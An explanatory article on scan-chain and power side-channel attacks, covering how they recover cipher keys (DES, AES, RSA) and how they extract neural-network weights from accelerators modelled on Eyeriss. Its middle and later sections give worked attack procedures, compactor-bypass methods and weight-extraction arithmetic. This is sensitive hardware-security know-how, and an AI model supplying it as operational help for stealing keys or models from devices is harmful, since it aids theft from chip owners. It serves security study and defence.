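# Cryptographic chip defences against scan-chain and side-channel leakage, and whether they transfer to machine-learning hardware

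## Scan chains, side channels and neural network accelerators

A cryptographic chip encrypts, decrypts or signs data with a secret key held inside it. Payment cards and satellite-television decoders contain such chips, and most modern processors have special instructions for the same work. Designers keep the key off every ordinary output, but it can still leak through the circuits that manufacturers add for testing, or through the chip's power use and electromagnetic radiation, which vary with the data it processes. Engineers have worked on defences against both kinds of leak for more than twenty years.

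Chips that run neural networks have the same kind of test circuits, and their power use also varies with their data. Their secret is the network's weights, the numbers set by training that determine what the network computes. Training takes curated data, expensive computation and skilled people, so a competitor may well want to copy the weights. Whether defences designed for keys can protect weights depends on how each kind of chip stores and moves its data, and on how an outsider can observe that data.

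### Why chips carry test circuits

Every factory produces some defective chips, since even a speck of dust on the silicon wafer can ruin one. Manufacturers therefore test every chip before shipping it, and they want to find the bad ones early because testing costs more at later stages. McDermott (2018), in *Introduction to Design For Testability (DFT) & Manufacturing Test*, puts the cost of testing or debugging a chip at one to ten cents on the wafer and $100 to $1,000 in the field.

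Test engineers mostly use the stuck-at fault model, in which a defect holds one wire at 0 or 1 regardless of the rest of the circuit. To detect the fault, a tester has to drive that wire to the opposite value and see a difference on an output pin. Fault coverage is the percentage of these modelled faults that a set of tests detects. In lecture slides, Franzon relates coverage to the share of chips passing the tests that are faulty: if Y is the yield (the share of chips that come out good) and T is the coverage, that share is 1 − Y^(1−T). At a yield of 50%, it is 13% with 80% coverage, about 3% with 95% coverage and 0.7% with 99% coverage. A defence that lowers coverage by a few points can therefore let through many more faulty chips, a drawback that its circuit area does not reflect.

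Flip-flops make high fault coverage hard to reach. A flip-flop stores one bit and takes in a new one on each clock pulse, so what a chip does next depends on its input pins and on thousands of stored bits that a tester cannot directly see or set. Getting the chip into a state that exposes a given fault may take many clock cycles.

### Scan cells, shift and capture

Scan design removes the obstacle by placing a multiplexer, a switch that selects one of two inputs, in front of each flip-flop, which then becomes a scan cell. One input comes from the chip's logic, as before, and the other comes from the neighbouring scan cell. When the multiplexers select the second input, the cells form a long shift register, called the scan chain, that runs from a scan-in pin to a scan-out pin.

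A chip is in functional mode when it does its normal work and in test mode when its scan chains are usable. In test mode, a signal called scan enable sets the switches to select one of two operations, shift or capture. In a shift, each clock pulse moves every bit one cell along the chain. In a capture, the cells disconnect from their neighbours for one pulse and store whatever the logic feeds them.

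In an example chain of four cells, the logic gives cell 1 the value of cell 2, cell 2 the inverse of cell 4, cell 3 the value of cell 4, and cell 4 a 1 if cells 1 and 2 both hold 1 or if cell 3 holds 1. To check whether the wire from cell 3 to cell 4's logic is stuck at 1, the tester can load the pattern 1000, because cell 4 then receives a 0 in a healthy circuit and a 1 in a faulty one. The tester has to load the bit for the far end of the chain first.

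| Clock pulse | Operation | Bit fed in | Cells 1 to 4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shift | 0 | 0 ? ? ? |
| 2 | shift | 0 | 0 0 ? ? |
| 3 | shift | 0 | 0 0 0 ? |
| 4 | shift | 1 | 1 0 0 0 |
| 5 | capture | none | 0 1 0 0 if healthy, 0 1 0 1 if faulty |
| 6 to 9 | shift | the next pattern | the next pattern, while the response leaves at scan-out |

The tester, normally a machine that runs thousands of such patterns, compares the outgoing bits with the values a simulation predicts for a good chip. Software can generate the patterns because, with scan, it only has to analyse the logic between one set of flip-flops and the next. In *Design for Testability (DFT)*, Agrawal and Bushnell (2001) report that scan cut the pattern generator's running time from 5,533 seconds to 5 and raised coverage from 70.0% to 99.1% on a standard benchmark circuit with 2,781 gates and 179 flip-flops.

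Results like that explain why scan is so common. *Scan Attacks* (2026), lecture notes from the University of New South Wales, puts the share of chips with scan at about 80%. But anyone who can operate a scan chain can read and write its flip-flops. On a cipher chip, some of those flip-flops hold intermediate encryption results, from which an attacker can compute the key.

### Ports, compression and self-test

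Testers reach scan chains through probe pads while a chip is still on the wafer. Once the chip is packaged and mounted on a circuit board, they usually use the JTAG port, which IEEE standard 1149.1 specifies (IEEE, 2013). The port has four signals (clock, mode select, data in and data out) and an optional reset. Instructions and test data go in, and results come out, one bit at a time. IEEE made the 2013 edition inactive in March 2024, and a revision is under way.

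The standard's original purpose was boundary scan, which places a scan cell at each pin of the chip. One chip drives a value onto a board connection, and the tester checks that the value arrives at the next chip, which reveals bad solder joints. The same port can also give access to the internal scan chains, so it may expose the chip's internal state.

Loading all the scan cells in a large chip from a few pins takes too long, so designers use scan compression. They split the cells into many short chains, with a decompressor in front that expands a small input into bits for all the chains and a compactor behind that condenses the responses. The scheme in *Embedded deterministic test*, a 2004 paper, cut test data and test time by a factor of ten to a hundred. However, a tester can no longer control each bit separately. *Scan is NOT Secure*, from NYU Abu Dhabi, explains that flipping one cell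 may flip others too, which hinders attackers as well as testers.

With built-in self-test, the chip generates its own pseudo-random inputs, condenses the responses into a short signature and compares that with the expected one, so little internal data needs to leave the chip. Valea, Da Silva and colleagues (2019) write in *Stream vs Block ciphers for scan encryption* that cipher circuits suit this method because random data generally tests them well, but that relying on self-test makes diagnosis and repair in the field harder.

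### Side channels

A side channel is an unintended source of information about a computation. Execution time and sound can be side channels, but the important ones for chips are power use and electromagnetic radiation. Data-dependent circuits use most of their current to switch wires between 0 and 1, so the power used in a clock cycle depends partly on how many bits change.

Attackers use this to predict leakage, and *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual models. The Hamming-weight model assumes that leakage is proportional to the number of 1s in a value. The Hamming-distance model counts the bits that change when a register goes from one value to the next. Going from 00001111 to 11110000 flips eight bits, while going from 00001111 to 00001110 flips one.

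Correlation power analysis works on any secret that a chip combines with known data, including a neural network weight. Suppose a register holds a result that depends on a known input and one unknown byte of a key. The attacker records the power signal, known as a trace, for many different inputs. For each of the 256 possible bytes, the attacker then computes what the register would have held for each input and uses that to predict the power use. The correct byte's predictions tend to correlate best with the measurements. A neuron adds up products of inputs and weights one after another, and each step affects the power signal, according to *Double Strike* (2026). An attacker who knows the inputs and the first few weights can therefore test candidates for the next weight by computing the next running sum for each and comparing the predicted power use with the traces.

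Scan access and side-channel measurement require different equipment. Scan access gives exact bits but requires a working path into the chip's test circuits. Side-channel measurement doesn't need that path, only physical access to the running chip, but it gives noisy statistics.

### Inside an accelerator

A neural network accelerator is a chip, or a block within one, that speeds up the arithmetic of neural networks. Nearly all of that arithmetic is multiplying an input by a weight and adding the product to a running total called the partial sum. Eyeriss, a research chip from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a convenient example because its designers published its internals in detail and researchers later simulated an accelerator modelled on it to study scan attacks.

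Chen (2017), in *Eyeriss*, describes an array of 168 processing elements in 12 rows of 14. Each element has a 16-bit multiplier, an adder and three small local memories, or scratchpads, for weights, inputs and partial sums. A shared 108-kilobyte buffer feeds the array, and separate memory chips (DRAM) hold the complete network and the results of each layer. Finished sums return to the buffer and then go to DRAM, usually after passing through a unit that computes ReLU, the non-linear step that follows a neuron's sum. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. In *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain*, Potluri and Aysu work out a network's weights by reading, in simulation, the activation register at the ReLU unit's output.

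Whether a scan chain can reach stored data depends on how the designers built the store. Large stores use SRAM, dense blocks of memory cells that the chip reads and writes a word at a time. SRAM cells are not flip-flops and have no multiplexer, so they are not part of the chain, and manufacturers commonly test them with a separate self-test engine. Small, frequently used stores use registers, which are groups of flip-flops.

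| Store in Eyeriss | What it holds | Construction | Direct scan access |
|---|---|---|---|
| External memory | all weights, layer inputs and outputs | separate DRAM chips | no |
| Shared buffer, 108 kB | inputs and partial sums (100 kB), weights (8 kB) | SRAM | no |
| Weight scratchpad, 224 × 16 bits per element | weights | SRAM | no |
| Input scratchpad, 12 × 16 bits per element | layer inputs | registers | possible |
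| Partial-sum scratchpad, 24 × 16 bits per element | running totals | registers | possible |
| Activation register | a neuron's output after ReLU | register | possible |

"Possible" means that a typical test chain would include these registers unless the designer left them out, as some designs do to save area. Separately, Eyeriss uses a scan chain to load its configuration, such as each element's row and column number. The two register scratchpads hold about 97,000 bits in total across the array.

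The "no" entries do not rule out exposure through scan, because a word in SRAM becomes visible to scan as soon as the chip reads it into a flip-flop, and every weight passes through one on its way to a multiplier. Potluri and Aysu assume an attacker with less access, who cannot read the partial sums and sees only the activation register. Their simulated network uses 64-bit numbers, so the register takes 64 clock pulses to shift out.

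### A key and a set of weights

AES, the most widely used cipher, usually takes a 128-bit key. A chip can store the key in one register, and the designer knows which flip-flops ever hold any part of it.

Weights are harder to isolate on a chip than a cryptographic key. The networks in Potluri and Aysu's experiments have between 210 and 100,480 parameters. In *Eyeriss*, Chen, Krishna and colleagues (2016) ran AlexNet, an image classifier with 2.3 million weights in the layers they processed, and cite 14.7 million for another, VGG16. Large language models have billions. Going by the sizes in the table, Eyeriss can hold about 42,000 weights on the chip at a time, less than 2% of AlexNet's. The rest stream in from external memory and through the array while the network runs. A designer therefore has no small set of secret flip-flops to wall off, because the weights and the results that depend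 on them pass through much of the data path.

In other respects, weights are harder to steal than cipher keys. A cipher scrambles its data so thoroughly that intermediate values look random, and a power attack needs that randomness to tell one guess from another. A neural network discards information as it computes, and its values vary less in deeper layers. Rounding also hinders the attacker, because several candidate weights can produce the same sum. In the 16-bit floating-point format, for example, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.003 to 8 gives 8. Qaiss and colleagues simulated power attacks without measurement noise, the best case for the attacker. Recovering the AES key took fewer than ten traces. Copying an eight-layer network closely enough to match its accuracy took 5,000, and 200,000 were not enough for the 21-layer ResNet-18.

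That comparison already uses a looser standard for the network, which is right because slightly wrong weights may classify images as well as the originals, whereas a key with one wrong bit decrypts nothing. A defence that leaves an attacker with only an approximate copy therefore protects a key completely but may do little to protect a network.

### What a defence costs

A defence's overhead is what it adds to a design, and designers count added circuitry in gates or as a percentage of area. Scan itself has overhead. Agrawal and Bushnell count a plain flip-flop as ten gates and a scan cell as fourteen, so scan increases the gate count of a chip with g gates of other logic and n flip-flops by a fraction 4n / (g + 10n). For 100,000 gates of other logic and 2,000 flip-flops, that is 6.7%. Wiring takes up further area. On a real 2,000-gate chip, the measured increase in area was 11.9% with a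 careful layout and 16.9% with a simpler one.

The multiplexer also slows the chip, because every signal passes through it on its way to a flip-flop. The same chip ran at 91% of its former clock rate with the careful layout and at 87% with the simpler one. For defences that add steps to a computation, latency (the time or number of clock cycles from input to result) is more informative than clock rate. Power or energy per operation matters most on battery-powered devices. Test time in clock pulses is roughly the chain length multiplied by the number of patterns, so a single chain of 2,000 flip-flops tested with 500 patterns needs about a million pulses. Lower fault coverage means that more faulty chips reach customers.

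A defence's percentage area overhead depends on the baseline. In Eyeriss, the multipliers and adders take up only 7.4% of the core's area, while on-chip storage takes two-thirds. A defence that doubled the area of the multipliers and adders would therefore have an overhead of 100% relative to those circuits, but 7.4% relative to the whole core.

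## How scan access reveals a cipher key

The simplest scan attack is to read the key itself. Hackers read the secret decryption key out of several types of satellite television receiver through the JTAG port, and could then watch channels they had not paid for. A designer can prevent this by leaving the key register out of the scan chain, but the chain still holds the cipher's intermediate results.

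Yang, Wu and Karri (2004), in *Scan Based Side Channel Attack on Data Encryption Standard*, showed that the intermediate results are enough to break a chip running DES, the cipher that AES replaced. They ran the chip in functional mode on pairs of inputs that differed in one bit, switched to test mode and shifted out the registers. They compared the two outputs to work out each flip-flop's position in the chain, and then needed only three more inputs to find the key. DES is vulnerable because each of its eight substitution tables, called S-boxes, takes in only six key bits per round. An attacker who can see the output of one S-box has 64 possibilities to check, and any given output fits exactly four of them, so a few more inputs eliminate the wrong ones.

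The same researchers attacked AES the following year. Their attack also starts by stopping the chip after one round, but it needs more inputs because AES has a longer key than DES and mixes its data more thoroughly.

### One round of AES

AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, arranged in a square of four rows and four columns. Before the first round, the chip combines the input with the secret key by XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. With a 128-bit key, ten rounds follow, and each normally has four steps:

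1. The S-box replaces each byte with another one from a fixed, public table.
2. ShiftRow rotates the rows by zero to three places, so bytes that shared a column move to different ones.
3. MixColumn combines the four bytes of each column, so that each new byte depends on all four old ones.
4. KeyXor combines the result with a round key, which the chip derives from the secret key.

In *Secure Scan*, Yang, Wu and Karri describe a common hardware design that does the opening XOR and the first round in one clock cycle, then stores the result in a 128-bit round register. They assume the scan chain includes this register but not the key registers.

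If the attacker changes one input byte, the S-box output for that byte changes too. ShiftRow moves the changed byte, and MixColumn spreads the change over the four bytes of one column. The final XOR spreads it no further, so after one round the change can affect only 32 of the register's 128 bits.

### Finding the round register in the chain

The attacker doesn't know the order of the scan chain, because layout software links neighbouring cells to keep the wires short. The chain may also contain hundreds of flip-flops unrelated to the round register. To find the register's flip-flops, the attacker resets the chip, loads an input, runs one clock cycle, switches to test mode and shifts everything out. The attacker then repeats this with an input that differs in one byte. Any position that differs between the two outputs holds one of the 32 register bits that the changed byte can affect.

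One comparison usually reveals only some of the 32 bits, since many happen to keep their value. In a simulation, Yang and colleagues needed six inputs on average, and 15 in the worst case, to find all 32. The register has four such groups, so locating the whole register takes 24 inputs on average.

The attacker now knows which 32 positions hold the register's bits but not their order, and so cannot read the register's value. The attacker can still count how many bits differ between two runs, because the count is the same in any order.

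### Counting the bits that differ

XORing the outputs of two runs also cancels the round key that the chip adds at the end of the round, because both outputs contain it and XORing a value with itself gives zero. The result depends only on the two bytes that entered the S-box.

For the byte under attack, the attacker sends pairs of the form 2t and 2t+1, that is, two numbers that differ only in their last bit. The opening XOR with the key byte changes both numbers but leaves the difference between them as it was. The two bytes that enter the S-box therefore also differ only in their last bit. There are just 128 such pairs, and the attacker can calculate in advance how many of the 32 register bits each pair will flip. The counts lie between 7 and 25, and most of them fit more than one pair. Four of them fit only one:

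| Register bits that differ | The two bytes that entered the S-box |
|---|---|
| 9 | 226 and 227 |
| 12 | 242 and 243 |
| 23 | 122 and 123 |
| 24 | 130 and 131 |

The count of 9 can be checked by hand. The S-box turns 226 into 152 and 227 into 17, and these outputs differ in three bits. MixColumn passes that difference unchanged to two of the four bytes in the column, giving six differing bits. It multiplies the difference by 2 for one of the other bytes and by 3 for the last, using the cipher's arithmetic, which gives two differing bits and one differing bit respectively, for a total of nine.

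Suppose the attacker sends 100 and 101 and counts nine differing bits. The bytes entering the S-box must have been 226 and 227, in one order or the other. Since XOR undoes itself, the key byte is either 100 XOR 226, which is 134, or 100 XOR 227, which is 135. The attacker can't tell which from the count, because swapping the two inputs gives the same result. *Secure Scan* does not mention this ambiguity, but Das (2013) points out in *Differential Scan-Based Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* that two candidates for each of the 16 bytes leave 2^16, or 65,536, possible keys. A computer can try them all in a moment against one known input and its encrypted output.

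Four of the 128 pairs are useful, so Yang and colleagues expect an attacker to try 32 pairs to find one, or 512 for all 16 key bytes. They add the 24 inputs used to locate the register and report a total of 544, but the correct sum is 536, as given in *Scan-based Attacks against Cryptography LSIs and their Countermeasure* (Nara, 2011). Both totals also count each pair as one input instead of two. An attacker who never repeats a pair needs about 26 attempts per byte, or 52 inputs, so the whole attack takes roughly 850 inputs. The correction makes little practical difference, since a chip can process 850 inputs almost instantly and the scanning takes little longer.

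### What the attack needs

The attacker must be able to choose the inputs, operate the scan chain, and know both the algorithm and roughly when the chip finishes the first round. Standard cipher algorithms are public. The timing may be harder to find, but Das notes that a power trace can show when an operation ends.

Results computed with the real key must also remain in the registers when the chip switches from functional to test mode. The attack fails if the chip clears its registers at that point, or if it never allows scan access while the key is in use. A later attack stays in test mode throughout, so clearing the registers at the switch does not stop it, but it works only if the chip uses the same key in both modes. Erasing the key on reset does not prevent the attack on AES. Instead of resetting the chip, Yang and colleagues return it to the same state by loading the same input each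 time and letting it run for ten cycles.

Finally, the register must hold a weakly mixed value. After one round, the attacker can work on each key byte separately, which leaves at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 possibilities, compared with 2^128 for the whole key. By the end of the second round, a change in one input byte has spread to all 16 bytes of the register, and the table of counts no longer applies. After the tenth round, the register holds only the encrypted output, which the attacker could have obtained without scan access.

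According to Valea and colleagues, manufacturers test chips with a temporary key, and the company that builds the finished device installs the real one later. An attack in the chip factory would therefore recover only the temporary key. Someone who holds the finished device could recover the real key if the test port still works.

### Noisier chains and other ciphers

The AES attack as first published works best on a standalone cipher circuit. On a real chip, the scan chain may also contain registers from processors, memory controllers and input-output circuits, whose contents change from run to run. These changes would interfere with the search for the 32 bits and make the count inaccurate.

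Nara's attack avoids both problems because it doesn't need to locate the register. The attacker guesses a key byte and calculates how one bit of the S-box's output would differ from a reference run as the input byte takes a series of values. MixColumn passes the S-box difference unchanged to two of the four bytes in the column, so if the guess is right, the predicted pattern of 0s and 1s must appear at some fixed position in the scanned data. The attacker searches every position for it, and can include scans from several clock cycles if unsure when the first round ends.

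In simulations with 10,000 random keys, an improved version of this method needed an average of 225 inputs when the chain held only the round register, and 321 when the chain also held 3,968 random bits. The increase is small because each extra input halves the chance that a wrong guess matches some position by accident. Hiding the round register among thousands of other flip-flops therefore does little to slow this attack.

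The same search works on RSA, a public-key cipher whose secret is an exponent. To decrypt, a chip raises the message to that exponent and keeps the remainder after division by a public number, the modulus. A common method goes through the exponent's bits from left to right. At each bit, the chip squares the value in its register, and if the bit is 1, it also multiplies the result by the message.

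Nara gives a small example with message 156, modulus 377 and secret exponent 23, which is 10111 in binary. The leading bit is always 1, so the register first holds 156. Squaring gives 208. If the next bit were 1, the chip would then multiply by 156 and get 26, but 26 never appears in the register, so the bit is 0. At the following bit, squaring gives 286 and multiplying would give 130. That value does appear, so the bit is 1. The attacker recovers the rest of the exponent the same way, one bit at a time. Exponents in real use have 1,024 bits or more, so guessing the whole exponent at once would be hopeless.

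Elliptic-curve ciphers, another kind of public-key system, compute their results from the secret bits through a similar sequence of doublings and additions. In simulation, Nara needed only 30 to 40 inputs for either kind. Das also cites scan attacks on stream ciphers, which encrypt by XORing the message with a long pseudo-random sequence. The chip generates that sequence from its internal state, so an attacker would naturally try to recover the state.

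### Compressed scan chains

Da Rolt, Di Natale and colleagues (2011), in *Scan Attacks and Countermeasures in Presence of Scan Response Compactors*, found that the attack still worked, and required little computation, when scan compression let the attacker see only condensed responses. A typical compactor XORs together the bits that leave several chains on the same clock pulse. Designers could reasonably hope that this would hide the register, and Mentor Graphics promoted its embedded deterministic test scheme as secure for that reason.

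The attack still works on compacted responses because the compactor also uses XOR. When the attacker XORs two compacted responses, every flip-flop that held the same value in both runs cancels, as it does without compression. The attacker loses information only when two changed bits leave their chains on the same pulse and enter the same XOR. They then cancel each other, and the attacker's count of changed bits is too low. How often this happens depends on how the 32 bits are spread over the chains.

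Commercial tools add another complication in how they handle unpredictable flip-flop values, such as leftover memory contents. A single such value could spoil a whole compacted response. Some tools use response masking, which blocks chosen chains from reaching the compactor. The blocking can stay fixed during a test or change as the data shifts out. Other tools connect each chain to several outputs so that one unpredictable bit cannot spoil all of them.

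Das emulated three commercial designs in software, placed the 32 bits at random and recorded how often the correct key byte ranked first. "Pulses" in the table is the number of different clock pulses on which the 32 bits reach the compactor. The bits are spread over 32 chains in each case.

| Test structure | Bits on 32 pulses | Bits on 16 pulses |
|---|---|---|
| Chains wired to several outputs (Synopsys) | 74.9% | 30.3% |
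| Fixed response masking (Cadence) | 81.9% | 20.8% |
| Changing response masking (Mentor Graphics) | 82.2% | 20.5% |

Bunching the bits together reduces the success rate, but an attacker who fails on one chip layout can adapt. Das found that trying more test inputs raised the success rate against response masking, because each input produces a different mask and some masks let more of the useful bits through. An attack with 1,000 test inputs took under a second of computing time.

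In *Security of Countermeasures Against State-of-the-Art Differential Scan Attacks*, Ege, Das and colleagues describe a later version of the attack that largely removes the dependence on layout. The attacker guesses a key byte, then chooses input pairs that would produce one fixed difference at the S-box's output if the guess were right. Everything after the S-box in that round, including the compactor, only moves and XORs bits in a fixed way, so the difference in the scanned response is the same for every pair if the guess is right and varies if it is wrong. The attacker no longer needs an accurate count, and a single visible bit that depends on the key can be enough. The attacker also keeps the test input unchanged so that the chip applies the same mask to each run.

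Ege and colleagues combined each of the three kinds of test structure with partial scan, which leaves some of the key-dependent flip-flops out of the chain. In 10,000 trials of each combination, the attack found the key byte at least 99.59% of the time. The trials used software emulations of the test circuits, so they don't include the work of gaining access to the scan chain on a real product.

One form of compression, the signature register, resisted attack much better. It condenses successive responses into a single value, and the tester reads only the final result. When Das added one to the fixed-masking design, in the arrangement most favourable to the attacker, the attack's success rate fell from 94.2% to 3.6%. The register helps only if the chip hides its earlier states, because an attacker who can read it after every clock pulse can again separate the individual responses.

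## How scan access reveals a network's weights

In 2021, Potluri and Aysu published the first scan attack on a neural network. It works much like the attacks on ciphers, but the mathematics is easier. Cipher designers pick S-boxes whose outputs have no simple relation to their inputs, and the AES attack gets around this with a table of counts. A neuron only multiplies and adds, and ReLU leaves positive results unchanged. While the result stays positive, any change in an input changes the output in exact proportion, so the attacker only has to measure a slope.

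### Measuring one weight

Besides the products of inputs and weights, a neuron's sum includes a constant called the bias. To find the weight on the first input, the attacker sets every other input to zero. If c is the first input, w its weight and b the bias, the activation register then holds

f(c) = max(0, c × w + b)

In the example that Potluri and Aysu work through, from a network that recognises handwritten digits, w is 0.0385 and b is −0.0236. The attacker knows neither and begins by raising c from zero. The register reads 0 until c reaches about 0.61, where the product first outweighs the negative bias (0.0236 / 0.0385 = 0.61). Readings of 0 say almost nothing about the weight, so the attacker moves well above the threshold, to c = 1.4. From there a small step d in either direction keeps the neuron active, and two readings are enough:

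w = (f(c + d) − f(c)) / d

With an input of 1.4, the register holds 1.4 × 0.0385 − 0.0236 = 0.0303. Raising the input by d = 0.1 changes this to 0.03415. Dividing the difference, 0.00385, by 0.1 gives the weight, 0.0385. The bias cancels in the subtraction, much as the round key cancels in the attack on AES, and the attacker then recovers the bias from 0.0303 − 1.4 × 0.0385 = −0.0236.

The seventh weight of the same neuron is negative. The register therefore stays at 0 for positive inputs and becomes nonzero only below −0.32, and the attacker measures it at −1.1. This works in the first layer because the attacker supplies its inputs directly.

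### Reaching the deeper layers

The attacker chooses the network's input but not the input to the second layer. Changing one network input changes the output of every active neuron in the first layer, and each of those changes reaches the second layer through a weight the attacker doesn't know yet. One reading therefore gives one equation with as many unknowns as the first layer has neurons.

Potluri and Aysu look for an input that makes all but one first-layer neuron output 0, so only that neuron affects the second layer. Suppose its weight on one input value is known to be 0.0385. The attacker raises that value by 1 and sees a second-layer neuron's output rise by 0.0077. The weight between the two neurons must be 0.0077 / 0.0385 = 0.2. The attacker repeats this for every pair of neurons in the two layers, then uses the recovered weights to attack the third layer in the same way.

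The right input makes the chosen neuron's sum positive and every other neuron's sum zero or negative. These conditions are linear inequalities, which the attacker can write down because the previous stage revealed the weights in them. Standard optimisation software solves such systems quickly, whereas a random search on a computer cluster tried more than ten billion candidates in a week without success.

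The method needs an extra step to recover some negative weights. After the first layer, all inputs are zero or positive, so a neuron with a negative bias outputs 0 if its only active input has a negative weight. To keep the output above zero, the attacker also activates a neuron with a known positive weight strongly enough. When no input satisfies all the inequalities at once, the attacker lets neurons with known weights stay active and subtracts their contribution.

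### From classification to scan-out

For each reading, the chip classifies an input in functional mode, at its normal clock speed, until the activation register holds the output of the neuron under attack. The attacker then stops the clock, turns on test mode and scan enable, and shifts the register out with a slower clock. All inputs enter by the ordinary route rather than through the scan chain, so the chip has to compute the first two layers again before the attacker can read the third. Like the first attack on AES, the method depends on the registers keeping their contents when the chip changes mode.

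Potluri and Aysu target the activation register because they assume the attacker can't read the chip's configuration registers, and so can't tell where each partial sum is stored. The activation register holds a known neuron's output after a known number of clock cycles. Partial sums would be easier to exploit if the attacker could identify them, since ReLU hasn't yet set the negative ones to zero. Removing only the activation register from the scan chain would therefore give little protection.

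The attacker also has to know which position in the chain holds which bit. The AES attack needed only a count of changed bits, but a number's sign bit and its last fractional bit are not interchangeable. Potluri and Aysu assume that the attacker learns the order by reverse-engineering the chip. They don't consider scan compression. An XOR compactor would mix the activation bits with those of other registers, many of which also change when the input changes, so the subtraction above would no longer work.

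Their figure of 64 clock pulses per reading holds only if the activation register has its own short scan chain. In a chip like Eyeriss, a single chain that also ran through the register scratchpads would be about 97,000 bits long. Shifting it out at 10 MHz would take about a hundredth of a second, which is slower but unlikely to deter an attacker.

### The 2021 results

Potluri and Aysu tested the attack on six fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. They ran it against a C program modelled on a public simulator of Eyeriss. The program computed each layer as an accelerator would and passed the activation values to the attack, so the experiment tested the attack's mathematics but not the use of a real test port.

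The table compares the attack with one that Carlini and colleagues published in 2020, which uses only a network's inputs and outputs. A 784-32-1 network has 784 inputs, one hidden (intermediate) layer of 32 neurons, and one output. A query is one input given to the network.

| Network | Queries with scan | Queries without scan | Largest weight error with scan | Largest weight error without scan |
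|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 15,300 | 602,000 | 2^−53.3 | 2^−30.2 |
| 784-128-1 | 43,200 | 2,970,000 | 2^−49 | 2^−29.4 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 446 | 65,500 | 2^−45.9 | 2^−36 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 1,180 | 140,000 | 2^−45.4 | 2^−37 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 2,200 | 228,000 | 2^−43.5 | 2^−27.1 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 8,190 | 371,000 | 2^−44.2 | 2^−39.7 |

For the first network, the scan attack took 2^13.9 queries, or about 15,300. Even at a hundredth of a second per reading, the scanning would take under three minutes. The largest error in any weight, 2^−53.3, is about as small as the 64-bit format's rounding error for numbers near 1.

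The headline result is that scan access made the attack 2^20.7, or 1.7 million, times more accurate on average. This is an arithmetic mean, and most of it comes from the first network, where the error shrank by a factor of nine million. For 80-40-20-1 it shrank by a factor of 23. The extra accuracy is of little use to a thief, because even the worst copy made without scan was within 0.00000001 of every weight. Scan access also cut the number of queries by a factor of 40 to 150, a more useful and consistent gain.

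The comparison is also out of date. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack whose running time grows polynomially with the network's size, whereas the 2020 attack's running time grows exponentially. The newer attack needs no test port, so closing the port would not stop it.

### Solving for whole layers at once

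The 2021 method needs at least two readings per weight, and suitable inputs become harder to find as networks get deeper. *Scalable Scan-Chain-Based Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Jiang, Potluri and Ho, 2023) avoids this search by using random inputs. The attacker reads every neuron in every layer and solves for the weights by least squares, the standard method for fitting linear equations to data.

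Their networks use the sigmoid function in place of ReLU. It maps every sum to a value between 0 and 1, and each output corresponds to exactly one sum, so the attacker can recover the sum from the output. For example, a neuron might have weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the attacker reads 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. Undoing the sigmoid gives sums of 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. The first is the bias, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights.

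A neuron with 784 inputs has 785 unknowns (784 weights and a bias), so the attacker needs 785 queries. The attacker can reuse these queries for the other neurons and the later layers, because the readings from one layer are the inputs to the next. The number of queries needed is therefore one more than the width of the widest layer that feeds another. It ranged from 785 to 2,049 for the 14 networks in the study, all trained on a standard set of digit images.

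In 12 of the 14 cases, the copy matched the original's accuracy on 10,000 test images. In the other two it lost 0.11 and 0.96 percentage points. The copies did not always have the same weights as the originals, but they would still serve a competitor who wants a working product. The weights could differ because sigmoid outputs in deep layers crowd towards 0 and 1, which makes some readings redundant. In one five-layer network, each neuron in the third layer had 129 unknowns but the readings gave only 107 independent equations. Many sets of weights fit, and Jiang and colleagues picked the one with the smallest values. With 550 queries, fewer than the equations strictly require, most copies reached about 90% accuracy.

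Jiang and colleagues also reran the 2021 attack. It copied the five networks with a single hidden layer almost perfectly but lost accuracy on all nine deeper ones. On five of those, the solver failed for an entire layer, and accuracy fell to around 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten digits. These five failures account for nearly all of the new method's 32-point average improvement. The choice of solver may also explain part of the difference, since the rerun used a free one and the original attack used a commercial one from IBM.

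The reduction in queries depends heavily on what each query reveals. For the network 784-32-10, Jiang and colleagues count 785 queries for their method and 51,530 for the older one, a 66-fold reduction, but their attacker reads all 42 neurons for each input. If a run of the chip revealed only one neuron's output, as in the 2021 attack, 785 inputs would take 785 × 42 = 32,970 runs, and the reduction would be less than twofold. The figure of 51,530 is also hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, which reports about 15,300 queries for a network that differs only in having one output instead of ten. The nine extra outputs explain only about 600 of the additional queries.

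The least-squares attack doesn't yet cover ReLU, which replaces every negative sum with 0. Jiang and colleagues left this to later work, but the obstacle looks modest. An active ReLU neuron outputs its sum unchanged, so an attacker could discard the readings of 0 and use more inputs. Recovering the weights of rarely active neurons would take the longest.

The tests covered only two defences, neither of which protects the scan chain itself. Both distort the network's input to defeat adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. One of them, feature squeezing, smooths the image and reduces its number of grey levels. Smoothing made almost no difference to the attack. Cutting the input to a few grey levels hindered it more, because the attack works best with small input values and these were rounded to zero. Even then, inputs from the full range produced a usable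 but less accurate copy of the network.

### Who could carry out the attack

Both papers assume the attacker is at a test house, a company that packages and tests chips for the firms that design them. Test houses have scan access and the equipment to use it. They also run system-level tests, in which a complete chip does its normal work.

A test house may not have the weights, however, just as it sees only a cipher chip's temporary key, according to Valea and colleagues. An accelerator like Eyeriss is connected to the memory chips that hold its network only on the finished circuit board. The test house can check the accelerator's arithmetic with any network, including a public one.

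Someone who owns the finished device has access to the real weights but much less control over the chip than a test house has. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on neural network hardware, Potluri and Koushanfar (2024) consider it "extremely difficult" to stop an accelerator such as Google's TPU at an exact clock cycle during a classification, because the hardware is complex and a layer of software controls it. This should be much easier on a test machine, which supplies the chip's clock and control signals. The published attack thus combines a test house's control of the chip with a device owner's access to the weights.

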